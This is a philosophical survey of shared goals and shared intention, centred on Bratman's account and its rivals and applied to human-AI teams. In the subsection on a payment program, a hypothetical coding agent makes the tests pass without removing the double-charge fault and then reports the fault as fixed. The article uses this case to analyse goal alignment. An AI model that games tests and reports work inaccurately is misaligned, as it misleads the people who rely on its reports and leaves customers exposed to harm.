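# Shared Goals in Joint Activity Between People and AI Agents: Bratman's Account and Its Rivals

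## Joint activity and the question of sharing a goal with an AI agent

In a joint activity, two or more agents act together rather than merely side by side. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs or sing a duet act jointly, while passengers on a bus mostly do not. Philosophers have argued for some four decades about what distinguishes the two cases, and most of their answers appeal to something the participants share, such as an intention or a commitment. Researchers who study work with artificial intelligence have borrowed part of this idea to describe human-AI teams, in which one or more people and one or more AI agents work interdependently on a common task. AI agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions along the way. Researchers almost always define these teams as having a shared goal, but they seldom explain what sharing a goal means.

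### Walking together and walking alongside

The standard example comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990). Sue Jones is out alone on Horsebarn Road when a man begins to walk about a foot away from her. They are not walking together, and his closeness may disturb her for that reason. Gilbert then supposes that Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith, whom she would like to know better, and that Jack feels the same about her, so each wants to go on walking beside the other. But Sue looks worried, and Jack suspects that she would rather be alone. Jack is known as a recluse, so Sue guesses that he hopes she will turn back. Each has the goal of walking beside the other, but neither knows that the other has it, and they still do not seem to be walking together.

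Suppose next that both wishes are out in the open. Gilbert holds that this is still not enough for walking together, and offers a test. If two people are walking together and one draws ahead without noticing, the other may call out, a little sharply, that he must slow down, and both understand that she has the right to do so. People who merely know of each other's wishes have prudent reasons to keep pace, but their wishes alone give neither standing to complain.

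Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, accepts the contrast but doubts the test. A 2008 draft of his *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* adds a third person, a Stranger who walks alongside you and me as we walk down Fifth Avenue together. All three of us move at about the same speed without bumping into each other. Each does what suits him best given what the others are doing, and all of this may be out in the open. This description fits the Stranger as well as the two of us, so it cannot explain what joins you and me. Gilbert holds that the missing element is a joint commitment, which brings obligations. Bratman instead proposes a structure of interlocking intentions, and he thinks obligations are common but not necessary. For example, two admirers of Ayn Rand can sing together after each has told the other that neither owes anything.

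An example of John Searle's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, shows that movements alone do not determine whether people are acting together. People scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Only the dancers act together. Searle concluded that the difference must lie inside the participants, but *Shared Agency* suggests that this may be premature. The difference could instead lie, for example, in an earlier agreement or in the setting. Which explanation is right will matter a good deal when one participant is a machine whose inner states are disputed.

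### Goals, intentions and sharing

A goal is an outcome towards which an agent's actions aim. Someone kneading dough, for instance, aims at dough that will rise. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, use the word this way. They propose that an action has a goal when some state, structure or situation coordinates what the agent does in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about. This can be an intention, a habit or a biological function, so biologists can say that ants act to protect the fungus they farm without making any claim about ants' minds. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, instead define goals as mental representations of desired future states. The first usage has an advantage for AI agents, because one can ask what an agent's actions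 aim at before deciding whether it has a mind.

In Bratman's theory, an intention is a commitment to a plan that guides later reasoning and action. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) gives the example of a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan requires the planner to find a way to get there and rules out buying a ticket to Paris instead. A desire does neither. A person can want to be in Boston and want to be in Paris on the same day, knowing that both cannot happen, without being irrational.

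Two strangers who each want to reach the metro station have matching but separate goals. If one of them never gets there, the other can still succeed. A shared goal is a single outcome that each participant acts to bring about together with the others. When two friends walk to the station together, they succeed only if both of them get there.

Acting together takes more than producing a single outcome, such as one joint arrival instead of two separate ones. Butterfill and Sinigaglia illustrate this with two hunters who set out from villages on opposite sides of a mountain, each unaware of the other, and shoot the same bear at the same moment. Neither shot would have killed the bear alone, but the two together do. Both hunters aimed at the bear's death, yet they were not hunting together, as two friends firing the same shots from the same tree would be. Much of the philosophical dispute is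 over what acting together requires beyond a common outcome. Butterfill and Sinigaglia report that some listeners insist the two hunters act jointly no less than the friends do, which is a reason to treat such examples as a starting point and not as proof.

Something is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. While Jack and Sue keep quiet, each may be pleased with the company, but neither can count on the other feeling the same. Once Jack asks whether Sue would mind if he joined her, and she says that it would be nice, their willingness to walk together is common knowledge.

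### The "common goal" of a human-AI team

Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) give the most elaborate definition of human-AI teaming in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*. They mapped some 300 recent publications, examined the 45 most closely connected, and found no consistent definition, so they wrote their own. They define teaming as a process in which people and at least partly autonomous AI systems act as team members, bring complementary capabilities, and work "interdependently toward a common goal". The definition also requires changing roles, communication, a mutual sharing of intents, a shared picture of the task, and trust, but it does not explain the common goal further.

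Other surveys include much the same clause. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, treat shared goals as an essential characteristic of any team, including human-AI teams, and the 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* defines the field as collaborative work "to achieve shared goals". One exception is an earlier definition, quoted by Berretta and colleagues, that requires only collaboration and coordination leading to successful completion of a task and does not mention shared goals.

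In July 2026, two researchers at the University of York asked, "What does it mean to share a goal with an AI?" (Hughes and Habli, 2026, *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*). They also asked whether the goal should be described at the level of the single task or of the team. To find out what researchers had been studying, they searched three databases for work on human-AI teams up to April 2025 and narrowed 552 records to 53 papers, which report 54 experimental studies. For each study they noted how the team members depend on one another, whether they could swap roles, who leads and how they communicate, and then they grouped the studies that had the same combination. Five types account for 42 of the 54 studies.

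| Type of team | Studies | Members | Dependence | Leadership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI system | One acts, then the other | One member | The system suggests a label for a picture; the person decides |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 11 | Three or more | All work as a unit | Several members at once | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator photograph targets |
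| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | One person, one AI system | Back and forth | One member | Two cooks in a video game, each able to do only some of the steps |
| Paired Equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI system | Back and forth | Both members | Two players pass the ball and score in a car-football game |
| Group Equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All work as a unit | Several members at once | Three or four people and an AI system agree on quiz answers |

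Any member could do any other's job in the two "equanimity" types, while roles are fixed in the other three. Hughes and Habli conclude that findings about one type will often not apply to another. They are also unsure whether everything in the table is a team. In the AI Assistant studies, the person could do the whole task alone and is the only one who makes a final decision, so it is hard to say what makes the system more than a tool. The usual definition requires the AI system to have unique capabilities and count as a teammate, and applying it would exclude 25 of the 54 studies.

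The review leaves its own question about goals open. Hughes and Habli record a single goal for each study's team as a whole, most often winning a game (20 papers) or classifying objects (16). None of the four features used for the grouping captures whether the AI system's own actions aimed at that outcome or at something that usually accompanies it, and their checklist for future researchers includes the overall team goal but not who holds it. The sample may have made this omission easier to accept. It included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, a single researcher coded them, and games were the most common setting. The rules of a game fix what counts as winning and every player can see the score, but most work has no comparable score.

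### A coding agent and a payment program

Suppose a person asks a coding agent to fix a payment program that sometimes charges customers twice. When the bank is slow to reply, the program treats its request as lost and sends another. One of the program's automated tests simulates a bank that takes five seconds to reply and checks that the customer is charged only once. The agent makes the program wait ten seconds before retrying. Every test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the fault. A week later, a bank takes twelve seconds to reply, and a customer is charged twice.

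The agent may have aimed to make the tests pass or to remove the fault. If the tests had covered every case, achieving one would have achieved the other, and nobody would have needed to tell the two goals apart. But the tests are incomplete, so they can pass while the fault remains. The faulty repair alone doesn't show which goal the agent had, since an agent trying to remove the fault could have made the same change by mistake. A better clue is whether the agent would keep working after learning about the twelve-second reply, since it would have more work to do only if its goal was to remove the fault.

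Goal alignment is the degree to which the goal that guides an AI agent's actions fits the goal of the person or team it works with. In the payment case, alignment depends on the level of description, as Hughes and Habli suspected it might. Both parties are "repairing the payment program", but their goals may differ when described more specifically. Molinaro and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that this is usual when people work with AI systems, because the system rarely receives the reason for a request. Human goals come in layers, with small tasks serving larger purposes, and people leave many of the layers unspoken. Human colleagues can often fill the gaps from shared experience or by asking. AI systems have less information to work from, and the studies that Molinaro and colleagues cite find that agents drift away from the original objective over long exchanges. Lou and colleagues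 attribute the difficulty of aligning agents partly to people's struggle to put their own objectives into words.

The agent has a better target if the person writes the goal down, for instance by adding "no customer may ever pay twice for one order". But, as *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out, a written goal does not ensure that everyone interprets it compatibly, or that it stays current as the work changes. The person and the agent could still disagree about whether a customer who presses the button twice on purpose has one order or two.

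The gap matters in practice because people act as if it did not exist. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for harm, describes a user who believes in a shared plan while the agent follows a course that may not fit the user's goals. The paper calls this a "functional illusion" of cooperation. It does not claim that people and AI agents cooperate in Bratman's sense, but uses his conditions to locate where the agent's course departs from the plan the user believes in, as a step towards deciding who should be liable. In the payment case, a person who believes the agent shares their goal releases the program when the tests pass, but would have checked the slow replies first if they had thought the agent was aiming to pass the tests.

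Better alignment would still not give the person and the agent a shared goal. If the agent does aim to remove the fault, its goal matches the person's, just as the goals of the two strangers on the way to the station match, and those of the two villagers with the bear. To share the goal, both would also have to aim to remove the fault together, and it is unclear what would have to be true of the agent for it to have that aim.

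It is also unclear how much depends on that answer. The first question is therefore whether joint activity needs a shared goal at all, or whether a person and an agent could repair the program together while pursuing different goals. The second is whether interdependence, where what one agent does affects what another can do or gains, could replace the shared goal. The person cannot release the program until the agent has changed it, and the agent knows of the double charges only because the person reported them. Repairing the program together might require nothing more than this mutual dependence. The third question is how to model a shared goal precisely enough to build an agent that acts on it.

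## Bratman's account of shared intention and shared cooperative activity

Whether joint activity needs a shared goal depends on what sharing a goal involves, and Bratman gives an unusually detailed answer, which starts with individual planning. In his 2022 lecture, he conjectures that the ability people use to organise their own lives over weeks and months, together with some further elements, is also enough for acting together. If he is right, two people can paint a house together without a new kind of mental state or a group mind. The planning ability may not be enough without those further elements. In his *Routledge Lecture* (Bratman 2014), he leaves room for creatures that plan for themselves but cannot act together in this way, and mentions the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on great apes as a possible example.

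### Planning alone

Bratman thinks that plans are normally partial. Someone who has decided to visit a sister in Boston, for example, has probably not decided how to get from the airport to her house. People have limited capacity for working out details in advance, and they often lack the information they would need, such as whether the sister will have her car that day. The plan then guides how they settle the remaining details later.

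Three kinds of rational pressure guide planning. Means-end coherence requires the planner to fill in the means, such as the ticket to Boston, in time. Consistency requires that all of a person's plans could succeed together, as far as that person can tell, which rules out the ticket to Paris. Stability counts against reopening a settled question without new information. A traveller who reconsidered the trip every morning could hardly book a flight, and the sister could hardly take the day off work.

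A goal does not bring all these pressures. Bratman drew the distinction in *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984), and David Velleman illustrates it in *How To Share An Intention* (Velleman 1997) with an academic who applies for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that nobody can hold both. The academic can reasonably aim at both and let the institutions decide, but cannot reasonably plan on holding both. In *Shared Intention* (Bratman 1999), which first appeared in 1993, Bratman starts from plan-like intentions and does not reduce them to desires and beliefs. This makes a shared intention more demanding than a shared goal. Two people who aim at an outcome together can each also pursue something incompatible with it as a fallback, but they give up that freedom if they intend the outcome.

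### What a shared intention has to do

Bratman asks what a shared intention does before he says what it consists of. On his account, it coordinates the participants' actions, coordinates their planning, and provides a framework for their bargaining. Suppose Nora and Tom share an intention to paint their house. Tom holds the ladder while Nora climbs it. If Tom plans to buy the paint on Friday, Nora can plan to wash the walls on Thursday and leave the shopping to him. Because they have already settled that they will paint, they bargain about details such as the colour or who does the gutters.

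When two people share an intention, their plans must meet social versions of the norms that apply to one person's plans. The two sets of plans must be consistent with each other, and someone has to take care of each necessary step in time. If Nora and Tom each count on the other to buy the paint, each person's plan looks coherent, but neither buys it. Bratman looks for a combination of ordinary individual attitudes that would normally prevent such failures simply because each person keeps their own plans consistent and coherent.

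### The conditions

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig sets out the mature version of the conditions in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, his contribution to a symposium on Bratman's 2014 book. J stands for any activity, such as painting the house.

- **Intention:** Each of us intends that we J. Each also intends that we J by way of both our intentions that we J, and by way of responsiveness to each other in planning and action, and so by way of subplans that mesh.
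- **Belief:** Each of us believes that if both intentions persist, we will J because of them. Each also believes that the persistence of either intention depends on the other.
- **Interdependence:** The persistence of either intention does depend on the other.
- **Common knowledge:** All of the above is common knowledge between us.
- **Mutual responsiveness:** Our shared intention leads to our J-ing through open responsiveness to each other's intentions and actions, and this responsiveness keeps track of the joint activity that each of us intends.

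The first four make up a shared intention, which Nora and Tom can have a week before they start. The last concerns what happens when they act on it.

Nora and Tom must each intend that *they* paint the house. Suppose instead that Nora intends only to paint the front and Tom only the back, each expecting the other to do the rest. If Tom's ladder then breaks, Nora's prediction was wrong, but her own plan is unaffected. If she intends that the two of them paint the house, however, his broken ladder is an obstacle to her plan. She is then under pressure from means-end coherence to lend him her ladder, and from consistency not to promise it to a neighbour for the weekend.

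This is still not enough, as Bratman shows with what he calls the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together. Two people each intend that they travel to San Francisco together, but one plans to bring this about by throwing the other into the trunk of a car. The trip may well happen, but the kidnapper's plan does not depend on the victim's intention to go, and would work equally well if the victim had wanted to stay at home. Their intentions therefore fail to interlock. Bratman excludes this case by requiring that each person intend the activity by way of the other's intention.

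It also seems to exclude a case of Ludwig's in which nobody is forced to do anything. Four singers live around a courtyard, and each has found out that the other three are preparing the national anthem for an audition. They practise at six o'clock with the windows open. Each decides to sing along, intending that all four sing the anthem together, but assumes that the others don't know about this plan. At six they all sing. Each gets the intended result, but they have not intentionally sung together, because none of them saw the others as taking part in the same project.

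The belief condition requires Tom and Nora each to believe that their intentions depend on each other and to expect the project to succeed. It is not met if Tom thinks that Nora would keep her intention even if he lost interest, or if Nora expects nothing to come of the project. The interdependence condition requires that their intentions actually depend on each other.

Bratman distinguishes three sources of this interdependence. Sometimes neither person would want the activity without the other, as with Romeo and Juliet. Sometimes neither could manage it alone, as when two people move a piano. Or they may have exchanged assurances, so that each has an obligation to continue as long as the other does. Interdependence does not require assurances, and Bratman cites David Hume's two rowers, who pull together although they have never promised each other anything.

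The common knowledge requirement excludes pairs like Jack and Sue on Horsebarn Road while they keep their wishes to themselves. For Bratman, common knowledge supports interdependence, since Tom can hardly adjust his intention to Nora's if he has no idea what hers is, and it lets the two reason together about how to go on. In the 2022 lecture, the requirement is looser than the usual definition of common knowledge. The participants' attitudes should be "to a large extent out in the open", meaning that each participant has evidence from which to know them.

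Finally, the shared intention must lead to the result through the participants' mutual responsiveness. Suppose Nora and Tom start work with a shared intention but soon stop paying attention to each other, and finish the house only because they happen to choose different walls. The result is what they intended, but their responsiveness to each other did not produce it.

Some cooperation is prepackaged, however, with all the give and take done at the planning stage. Nora and Tom might agree on the colour, the walls and the dates in advance, after which Tom paints the back while Nora is abroad and she paints the front when she returns. Ludwig mentions saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission, in case the enemy discovers them, and synchronised divers, an example he takes from Bratman. These people plainly act together. Bratman accepts that joint intentional action does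 not require mutual responsiveness, so these cases limit where the condition applies but do not refute his theory.

### Two painters and two colours

The requirement that subplans mesh limits how much two people can disagree and still share an intention. Suppose Nora and Tom each intend that they paint the house, and neither would use force. But Nora plans to paint the whole house red, Tom plans to paint it all blue, both know this, and neither will give way. Their subplans cannot both succeed, and neither intends to find subplans that could. They therefore do not meet Bratman's conditions for a shared intention to paint the house, even though each could truthfully say, "I intend that we paint the house."

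Now suppose that they still disagree about the colour, but each intends that they paint the house in a way that both their plans allow. They now meet the requirement, because Bratman asks them to intend that their plans mesh, and the plans need not mesh yet. A shared intention can therefore structure bargaining. In choosing between red and blue, they are disputing how to carry out something they are already doing together, and each has a reason to try to resolve the dispute.

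Once they have settled on blue, their subplans can mesh even if they are quite different. Nora plans to paint the walls with a roller on Saturday, and Tom plans to paint the window frames with a brush on Sunday. She doesn't need to know which shop he will use, as long as it sells the right blue. If they discover that she has been thinking of a matt finish and he of a gloss, they have a new conflict, and the same intention gives them reason to settle it too.

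People who share an intention can want to defeat each other. Two chess players have incompatible plans for winning, but Ludwig points out that those plans do not frustrate their plans to play chess. On his reading, only subplans for the shared activity have to mesh.

Ludwig nevertheless doubts that subplans have to mesh completely. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began. Their plans do not mesh, but they intentionally paint the house together. If each had intended to paint it only through subplans that meshed in every detail, their intentions would have failed. Ludwig concludes that the content of a shared intention should include a margin for error.

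It is difficult to say how closely participants' plans must mesh. Ludwig imagines gangsters from two rival families in Miami, each with orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to invite the other to the same deserted lot and overpower him there, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their plans mesh until they arrive, and each depends on the other's intention, but nobody would say that they share an intention to go to New York. By contrast, someone who works with a sibling may quietly spoil a little of the sibling's work to avoid being outshone, without ever endangering the job, and the two still act together. Complete mesh is therefore too strict a requirement, since it excludes the siblings, but some mesh is not enough, since the gangsters have that. Ludwig suggests that participants must intend to be roughly "on the same page" about their roles when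 they act, but he does not specify exactly how close the agreement must be. His cases are objections to the details of the requirement more than to the idea behind it, since the gangsters fail to share an intention for much the same reason as the kidnapper with the car.

### Shared cooperative activity

Bratman first approached these questions through the narrower idea of shared cooperative activity. *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman 1999), first published in 1992, opens by noting that two people might paint a house together without cooperating, perhaps because neither knows what the other is doing, or because both know and neither cares. Guy Hoffman's summary, *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003), lists the three features that Bratman thinks cooperation adds: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. In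 a duet, each singer tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. Each is also committed to their singing the duet together, and is prepared to help if the other gets into difficulty.

Two of these features have clear counterparts in the later list. Commitment to the joint activity becomes the intention that we J, and mutual responsiveness appears both in what each person intends and in how they carry it out. Commitment to mutual support has no condition of its own because Bratman now derives it from the intention that we J. If I intend that we travel to Boston together, and I know that you cannot manage your luggage, then your difficulty threatens something I intend, and I am under pressure from means-end coherence to help. I would be under no such pressure if I intended only my own travel.

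The derivation holds only for people whose intentions have the full content that Bratman describes. It does not cover the two singing admirers of Ayn Rand because, as Ludwig recalls, neither intends to help if the other falters. Since they lack the commitment to mutual support, their singing is not a shared cooperative activity in Bratman's 1992 sense, but Ludwig still holds that they sing together intentionally.

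Shared intentional activity and shared cooperative activity also differ in whether they allow coercion. Olle Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* (2021), separates brute coercion, which bypasses the other person's intentions, from threats, which change what the other person has reason to intend. Bratman's conditions exclude brute coercion but allow threats. A landlord might threaten to evict a tenant who will not help with the painting, and the tenant might then form a genuine intention that the two of them paint, with subplans that mesh with the landlord's. In Bratman's 2014 book, this can be shared intentional activity but not shared cooperative activity, which he treats as a moralised notion that excludes threats as well as force.

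People may sometimes still be acting together even when one uses force on the other. Blomberg gives an example that he takes partly from Gilbert. Two people are cooking when the oven door falls open at a critical moment, and one shoves the other against it to save the dinner, despite loud protests. They may still have cooked the dinner together, though they did not do that part of it cooperatively. *Cooperation* goes further, arguing that people can share an intention without cooperating, and vice versa. This distinction means that evidence of a common aim is not by itself evidence of willingness to help.

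### Different reasons for the same goal

Nora and Tom can have different reasons for painting. In Bratman's own version of the case, one painter cannot stand the present colour and the other cannot stand the mildew, but each intends that they paint the house together. The conditions do not specify why each person must have this intention, and the pressures towards coordination work in the same way whatever the reason. Bratman thinks this matters for liberal politics, because people who disagree about a great deal can still act together.

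Different reasons for painting can still affect the work. The partner who cares about mildew will want to spend money on a treated undercoat, while the one who cares about colour will want to spend it on better paint. If they find a cheap wash that removes the mildew, the first partner may lose interest in painting, and because their intentions are interdependent, the other's may lapse too. People can share a goal without sharing their reasons for it, but they would be wise to find out each other's reasons.

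Blomberg adds the condition that each participant must believe or assume that their painting of the house is a single goal which both of them intend. This small addition concerns the difference between a shared goal and two matching ones. Without it, Nora and Tom could each have an intention with the right wording without realizing that the two intentions have the same object.

### Can I intend what depends on you?

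Velleman objects to the first step, in which I intend that *we* do something. He argues that forming an intention settles a question. When I form an intention to go to Boston, I make it the case that I will go, and I come to regard the matter as closed. I can do this only for matters that are up to me, and whether we will paint the house is partly up to you. I cannot settle the question and also leave part of the decision to you. An officer can form intentions about what "we" will do because the soldiers will obey, but that is not an intention shared between equals.

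He tests the point with the example of two people and a heavy sofa. Each can decide whether to lift one end. Each may lift in the hope that the other will too, in which case both have the goal of getting the sofa off the ground. But neither has settled that it will leave the ground, so in the strict sense neither intends it. If the objection succeeded, people who act together would have a common goal and a pair of coordinated individual intentions, and Bratman's stronger notion would not apply to anyone.

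Bratman's reply relies on the interdependence of the participants' intentions. Suppose I know that you will intend that we lift the sofa if I do, and that we will lift it if we both intend to. Then my intention helps to bring about yours, and together they lead to the lifting. I can be confident that we will lift the sofa if I keep intending that we do, and intending requires no more control than that. The same is true for you. Neither of us takes the decision away from the other, because each of us is confident about what the other will freely decide.

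Velleman saw this reply before his own paper appeared, and he says in a footnote that Bratman has "successfully refuted" the objection. He left the objection in the text because Bratman quotes and discusses it. He still makes a more modest complaint, that talk of intending what "we" will do restates the puzzle of shared discretion, which Bratman then has to solve by other means. This seems fair, since Bratman solves the puzzle by appealing to interdependence, and a pair of intentions that we J would not have been enough without it.

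Ludwig's main criticism concerns the same point. He asks whether the conditions on belief, interdependence and common knowledge add anything essential. A group facing high stakes might form all the right intentions even though each member thinks that the group will probably fail and that the others might well carry on without them. If they succeed, they have surely done it together intentionally, in which case the intention condition was sufficient by itself. Ludwig remarks that the set would still be sufficient if further conditions were added, but that this is equally true of a condition that everybody wears an orange hat. He concedes that the extra conditions are more relevant than hats because they help to keep the intentions stable.

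Bratman and Ludwig disagree about how much confidence an intention requires. Bratman answers Velleman by saying that each participant can be sufficiently confident of the other. Ludwig holds that a person's intention can guide action even when the person thinks success is unlikely, and he sees no reason to require more confidence in a group. If he is right, the interdependence condition helps support shared intention but is not part of what it is. But the members of his desperate group must first be able to form intentions about what they will all do. For anyone who accepts Velleman's premise that intentions settle matters, interdependence is what makes that possible.

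### Does "we paint" already mean painting together?

Another objection is that the account is circular. Bratman explains acting together through intentions that we J. If "we paint the house" already means that we paint it together in the full sense, then the intention contains the idea it was supposed to explain.

Bratman answers that the content of the intention can be cooperatively neutral, meaning that it describes behaviour that could occur with or without cooperation. In this weak sense, two people "travel together to Boston" if they are on the same plane, the Stranger on Fifth Avenue walks together with the other two, and the painters who neither know nor care about each other paint the house together. The rest of the structure (the interlocking, the intended mesh, the interdependence and the openness) turns this weak togetherness into the strong kind. The explanation therefore does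 not presuppose the cooperation it is meant to explain. Blomberg observes that Gilbert's theory faces a similar worry and that Gilbert could give the same reply.

Hoffman finds the distinction between neutral and cooperative descriptions somewhat superfluous, but the account would be circular without it. The distinction's weakness is that some activities are harder to describe neutrally than others. We can describe the visible result of painting or the movement of walking without mentioning cooperation, but it is much harder to describe a conversation that way. In his lecture slides, Bratman claims the neutral description only for the "basic case". He can therefore explain more complicated activities in terms of simpler ones, but each of them needs its own explanation.

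### Sufficient conditions and modest sociality

Bratman first presented his conditions for shared intention as both necessary and sufficient. He now claims only that they are sufficient, at least for robust forms of shared intention. When people satisfy them and their planning works as it should, they will normally be acting together. Bratman calls this a strategy of sufficiency. He wants to show that acting together requires nothing fundamentally different from what individual planners already have, and one way of building shared intention out of individual plans would be enough to show this, even if there were others.

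The weaker claim also helps Bratman with an objection from psychology. To meet his conditions, people must have intentions about each other's intentions, and Blomberg notes that young children appear to cooperate before they can think in such terms. Bratman replies that much of the content of these intentions may be tacit. Two people may consciously think only "we're doing this together" while being disposed to keep track of each other's plans, and to react with something like "oh darn it!" when they fail to support them. He adds that where even tacit intentions are missing, some other psychological mechanism may play the same role. But if several mechanisms can play that role, Bratman's conditions do not identify which one is operating in a particular pair, and smooth cooperation is not enough to show that two individuals have the intentions he describes. For adults, he relies on an inference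 to the best explanation. We know that people plan, and planning would account for both their long-term projects and their joint ones, so it probably does.

He also limits his account to small-scale joint activity in which no participant has authority over another, which he calls "modest sociality" in Bratman (2008) and later work. In the 1992 paper he considers only pairs, for simplicity, and in the 2014 lecture he contrasts duets and quartets with orchestras that have conductors.

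The restriction on authority affects Bratman's argument as well as its scope. Velleman's officer can settle what "we" will do by giving an order, even if the soldiers' intentions do not sustain the officer's in return. Bratman's solution describes a relation between equals, in which each person's intention sustains the other's, and it does not carry over without change to a conductor and a player, or to a user who gives instructions to a coding agent. Large groups raise a different problem. A duet ends if one player gives up, but an orchestra of eighty can play on without one of its violinists, so the other seventy-nine players' intentions do not depend on that violinist's in the way the conditions describe. Bratman acknowledges that interlocking and interdependence become more complicated in larger groups, and he sets those complications aside in the 2022 lecture.

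## Whether joint activity requires a shared goal

Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, so people may also be able to act together without a shared intention. Perhaps they need only a weaker kind of shared goal, or none at all. As Butterfill (2012) observes in *Joint Action and Development*, several researchers assert that all joint action involves shared intention, but none of them argues for it. The examples in the literature do suggest an argument, however, and it works by elimination:

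1. Joint and parallel activity can look alike.
2. Matching goals do not explain the difference, because people who act in parallel can have them too.
3. Correct predictions do not explain it either, because each party can foresee what the other will do without their acting together.
4. The difference therefore lies in an end that the participants pursue as theirs together.

### Graduates with and without a pact

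John Searle's example of the business-school graduates can test each step. The graduates have all studied Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which holds that people who pursue their own profit also benefit everyone else. Each sets out to make money, and intends in this way to do his part in helping humanity. If the members of one class make a pact on their last day to help humanity together, each by pursuing his own profit, they seem to have a joint project, though a strange one. The members of a class that makes no pact do not seem to have one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that they go on to act collectively.

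Both classes then do much the same things, such as opening shops and lending money. An observer might see no difference between them for years, and the first premise is only that they can look this similar.

The second premise also holds. Every graduate in either class has the goal of helping humanity, so matching goals cannot distinguish the classes. Searle used the example against the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, who had tried to build group intentions out of ordinary individual ones. On their analysis, a member of a group has a group intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success are in place, and believes that the members mutually believe this. The graduates without a pact appear to satisfy this analysis. Searle concludes, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes for *Joint Action*, that people can have the same goal, and know that they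 do, without "necessarily any cooperation among the members".

Correctly predicting what others will do is also not enough to make an activity joint. Graduates who know economics can predict that their classmates will chase profits, with or without a pact. Butterfill's handout *Joint Action* gives a sharper example. Two sisters getting off an aeroplane take revenge on a rowdy hen party behind them by standing so that they block the aisle. On another plane, two strangers happen to be standing in the same way. Each correctly expects the other to stay put, sees an opportunity, and intends that the two of them block the aisle. Each uses the other much as she might use a suitcase left in the way. Although the strangers predict each other's behaviour correctly and even intend that they both block the aisle, they do not seem to be acting together as the sisters are.

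The conclusion follows only if nothing else could explain the difference, but the pact gives the graduates obligations as well as a common end. Someone who thinks that obligations make an activity joint can therefore appeal to the same pact. To separate the two explanations, we can imagine that the graduates make no promises. They tell one another that they would like to help humanity together but that anyone may drop out at any time. They meet every year and talk one another out of trades that do harm. They still seem to be acting together, which suggests that the common end matters more than the promises. But pursuing an end "together" can mean several things, some far more demanding than others.

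### Four grades of sharing

Butterfill describes a man, Thomas, who pulls on one end of a boat to get it to the sea. He doesn't realise that Illaria is pushing the other end or that the boat would not move without her. If Illaria is equally unaware of Thomas, they have only matching goals. Each acts to move the boat and succeeds. Butterfill calls this a plural activity, a term he also applies to ants killing a large insect with many stings. He thinks most philosophers mean more than this by joint action.

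The next grade is a collective goal, which requires that something coordinate the agents' actions in a way that would normally help bring about the outcome. Suppose a rope runs from the boat through pulleys, and Thomas pulls on one end while Illaria, out of his sight, pulls on the other. The rope coordinates their pulling because it relates the force each exerts to the force the other exerts. The boat's reaching the water is therefore a collective goal of their actions, although neither knows that anyone else is there.

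Butterfill and Sinigaglia consider the proposal that people act jointly whenever their actions have a collective goal. They cite experiments suggesting that motor representations, which the brain uses to control movement, can give two people's actions such a goal without any planning. But they leave the proposal open because nobody yet knows whether the same mechanisms also produce cooperation and commitment. According to the notes for *Joint Action*, the proposal is too broad to pick out the cases that have mainly interested philosophers.

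Now let Thomas look up and see Illaria, and let her see him. They can then have what Butterfill calls a shared goal, for which he gives four conditions that are together sufficient:

- Each agent's actions are, or will be, individually directed to one and the same goal.
- Each agent can identify each of the others in a way that does not depend on knowing about the goal or the actions directed to it.
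- On balance, each agent expects every other agent she can identify to perform an action directed to the goal.
- On balance, each agent expects the goal to occur as a common effect of all their actions directed to it, her own and the others'.

The requirement to identify the others excludes two people in a crowded room who each intend to move a table and expect exactly one other person to intend the same, but don't know who. These expectations need not be knowledge or even belief. They can be the kind that psychologists measure in infants by timing how long the infants look at an event, as long as they also guide action rationally. Thomas must represent the goal of Illaria's actions, but he need not think about her intentions.

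People can have a shared goal without acting on it. Butterfill says that a shared goal drives the agents' actions when they act rationally on these expectations and this coordinates their actions in a way that would normally help produce the goal as a common effect. He claims that actions driven by a shared goal are joint actions. Once Thomas expects Illaria to push, for example, he can time his pulling to match, and if the boat sticks they can try rocking it. Butterfill adds that circumstances can block this coordination, such as when one person controls another by threats, or when two people who have to clean a table are each so keen to do it alone that they sabotage each other.

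The graduates' case shows why a shared goal also has to drive what people do. Even without a pact, they seem to meet all four conditions. Each aims to help humanity, knows who his classmates are, expects them to have the same aim, and expects the benefit to come from everyone's efforts. But each would open the same shop whatever he expected of the others, so only the market coordinates what they do. The graduates therefore have a shared goal in Butterfill's sense but are not acting jointly. It is less clear what his account implies about a pact that changes no one's conduct.

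In *Shared Goals and Development* (2015), Blomberg raises a different objection to Butterfill's conditions. Part of the role of a shared goal is to let people choose means suited to acting together rather than alone. Blomberg offers a counterexample to show that the conditions cannot play this role as they stand, and proposes an amended version that young children could still meet.

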